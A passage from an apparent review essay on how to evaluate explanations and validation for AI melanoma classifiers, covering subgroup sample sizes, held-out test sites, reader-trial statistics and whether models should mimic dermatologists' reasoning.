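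Evaluators should record patients' skin tone in the clinic, because skin looks darker in a badly lit photograph. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't resolve this problem from their images. Photographing the same patients under different lighting would show how much lighting affects a classifier's response.

A good result in a small subgroup is weak evidence that a classifier works well for that group. If a classifier recognises 18 of 20 melanomas on dark skin, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A test set has to include enough melanomas in each group to give a precise estimate, even if that means collecting more than a routine sample of the clinic's patients would contain.

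The researchers should also set aside all images from at least one hospital and one type of device for testing, because test images chosen at random from the training collection would share its lighting, cameras and photographic habits. Innani and colleagues found that most explanation studies in pathology used held-out images from the same institution as the training data. The choice of device especially affects how vessels appear, since pressing a dermoscope against the skin can squeeze the blood out of them. Photographing each lesion with several instruments, and with light and firm pressure, would show how much the classifier's output and explanation vary for the same lesion.

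### Counting clinicians, not readings

Suppose 40 dermatologists in a reader trial each diagnose 60 lesions. The trial has 2,400 readings, but it doesn't contain 2,400 independent pieces of evidence, because a cautious dermatologist will be cautious throughout. If each is assigned to one group, the effective number of readings is approximately

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of readings, m is the number per dermatologist and ρ is the correlation between readings by the same person. With a ρ of 0.1, the 2,400 readings are worth 2,400/6.9, or about 348. Doubling the number of lesions per dermatologist raises this only to 372, whereas doubling the number of dermatologists raises it to 696.

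The analysis should compare dermatologists, for example by calculating one result for each and then comparing the groups. It should also allow for variation between lesions, since a set of unusually easy melanomas would affect every dermatologist's results. If each dermatologist works under all conditions, in random order, the trial needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, but the benefit of an explanation can still vary between dermatologists.

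The same mistake can occur in evaluations without clinicians. Rahman and colleagues report that their significance test found effects in some null classifiers because it treated the generated images as independent. Retraining the same network also shifted the pigmentation effect by about as much as the uncertainty due to the images. An evaluation therefore needs several separately trained classifiers to support a claim about a type of classifier. One is enough if the claim is only about a single finished product.

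### Whether validated performance is enough

All these steps would be expensive, and some researchers think the effort belongs elsewhere. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods can't provide the reassurance people want about decisions for individual patients, and that thorough validation of a model's performance is a better safeguard. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warns against requiring explanations because, for a model that no one can interpret directly, they currently have to be added after the fact. Innani and colleagues describe a more recent survey in which 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but only recommended explainability.

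Medicine already accepts this reasoning for some treatments, which doctors prescribed based on trial results before anyone knew how they worked. There is also direct evidence that melanoma programs help. Allen and colleagues describe a study in which dermatologists recorded their decisions in the clinic and could then revise them after seeing an AI system's results. Sensitivity and specificity improved, and unnecessary removals of benign nevi fell by 19.2%. Establishing these benefits did not require showing that the system reasoned like a dermatologist.

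Validation covers only the conditions that someone thought to test. Surgical ink nearly halved the specificity of Winkler and colleagues' melanoma classifier, and a validation study using only unmarked lesions would have missed the problem. An audit of the features a classifier uses can suggest which conditions to test next. However, a comparison of performance provided the decisive evidence in that case, so explanations and validation work better together than as alternatives.

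Another reply is that a model's benefit to patients depends on whether clinicians follow it. Suppose dermatologists are right 75% of the time on their own and follow a 90% accurate model on a random half of lesions. Their accuracy is then 82.5%. If a model were only 87% accurate but its explanations persuaded them to follow it on 90% of lesions, their accuracy would be 85.8%. A less accurate model could therefore help patients more. But explanations have not been shown to change behaviour that much. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, explanations raised agreement with the model by only 2.4 percentage points. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could increase or decrease it.

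Innani and colleagues argue that explainability isn't always necessary but contributes to trust, especially for new systems and high-stakes decisions. The objection to relying on explanations seems strongest when the aim is to protect an individual patient, since clinicians have accepted wrong advice even when the fault was visible in the explanation. It is weaker for audits, where specialists have time to test an explanation and can follow it with a performance study.

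### Whether models should resemble experts

Matching dermatologists' reasoning may not be the right goal. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the clinicians relied on established medical knowledge, while the developers were more interested in discovering new patterns. Jin and colleagues hold that an explanation can be acceptable even when it contradicts prior knowledge, if it is faithful and either reveals the quality of the decision or helps people identify something new. They therefore don't regard clinicians' annotations as the ground truth for an explanation.

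A classifier that resembles a clinician is also less useful as a second opinion if it misses the same cases. Suppose a dermatologist and a classifier each miss 20% of melanomas, and a suspicion from either leads to a biopsy. Together they still miss 20% if they rely on the same features and miss the same lesions, but only 4% if their errors are independent. In reality, the figure would fall somewhere in between, and two independent readers would also raise more false alarms.

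A dermatologist can check whether a lesion has irregular vessels, but she can't easily check for a pattern that has no name. An unfamiliar feature could also be an accident of the training images. For example, the brown spots that influenced some of DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers could be a real sign of risk, or just more common in photographs from one clinic that treated many melanomas.

Researchers can test whether a feature is a valid sign of melanoma without asking whether experts already use it. A valid sign should predict melanoma at hospitals that contributed no training images, and it should add information beyond the patient's age and the known criteria. If people can see the sign, dermatologists who learn to recognise it should become more accurate on new lesions. If people can't see it, the classifier may still be useful, but its developers would have to rely on its performance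 in new patients. Explaining its output in terms of irregular vessels would then be misleading, even if the explanation sounded familiar.
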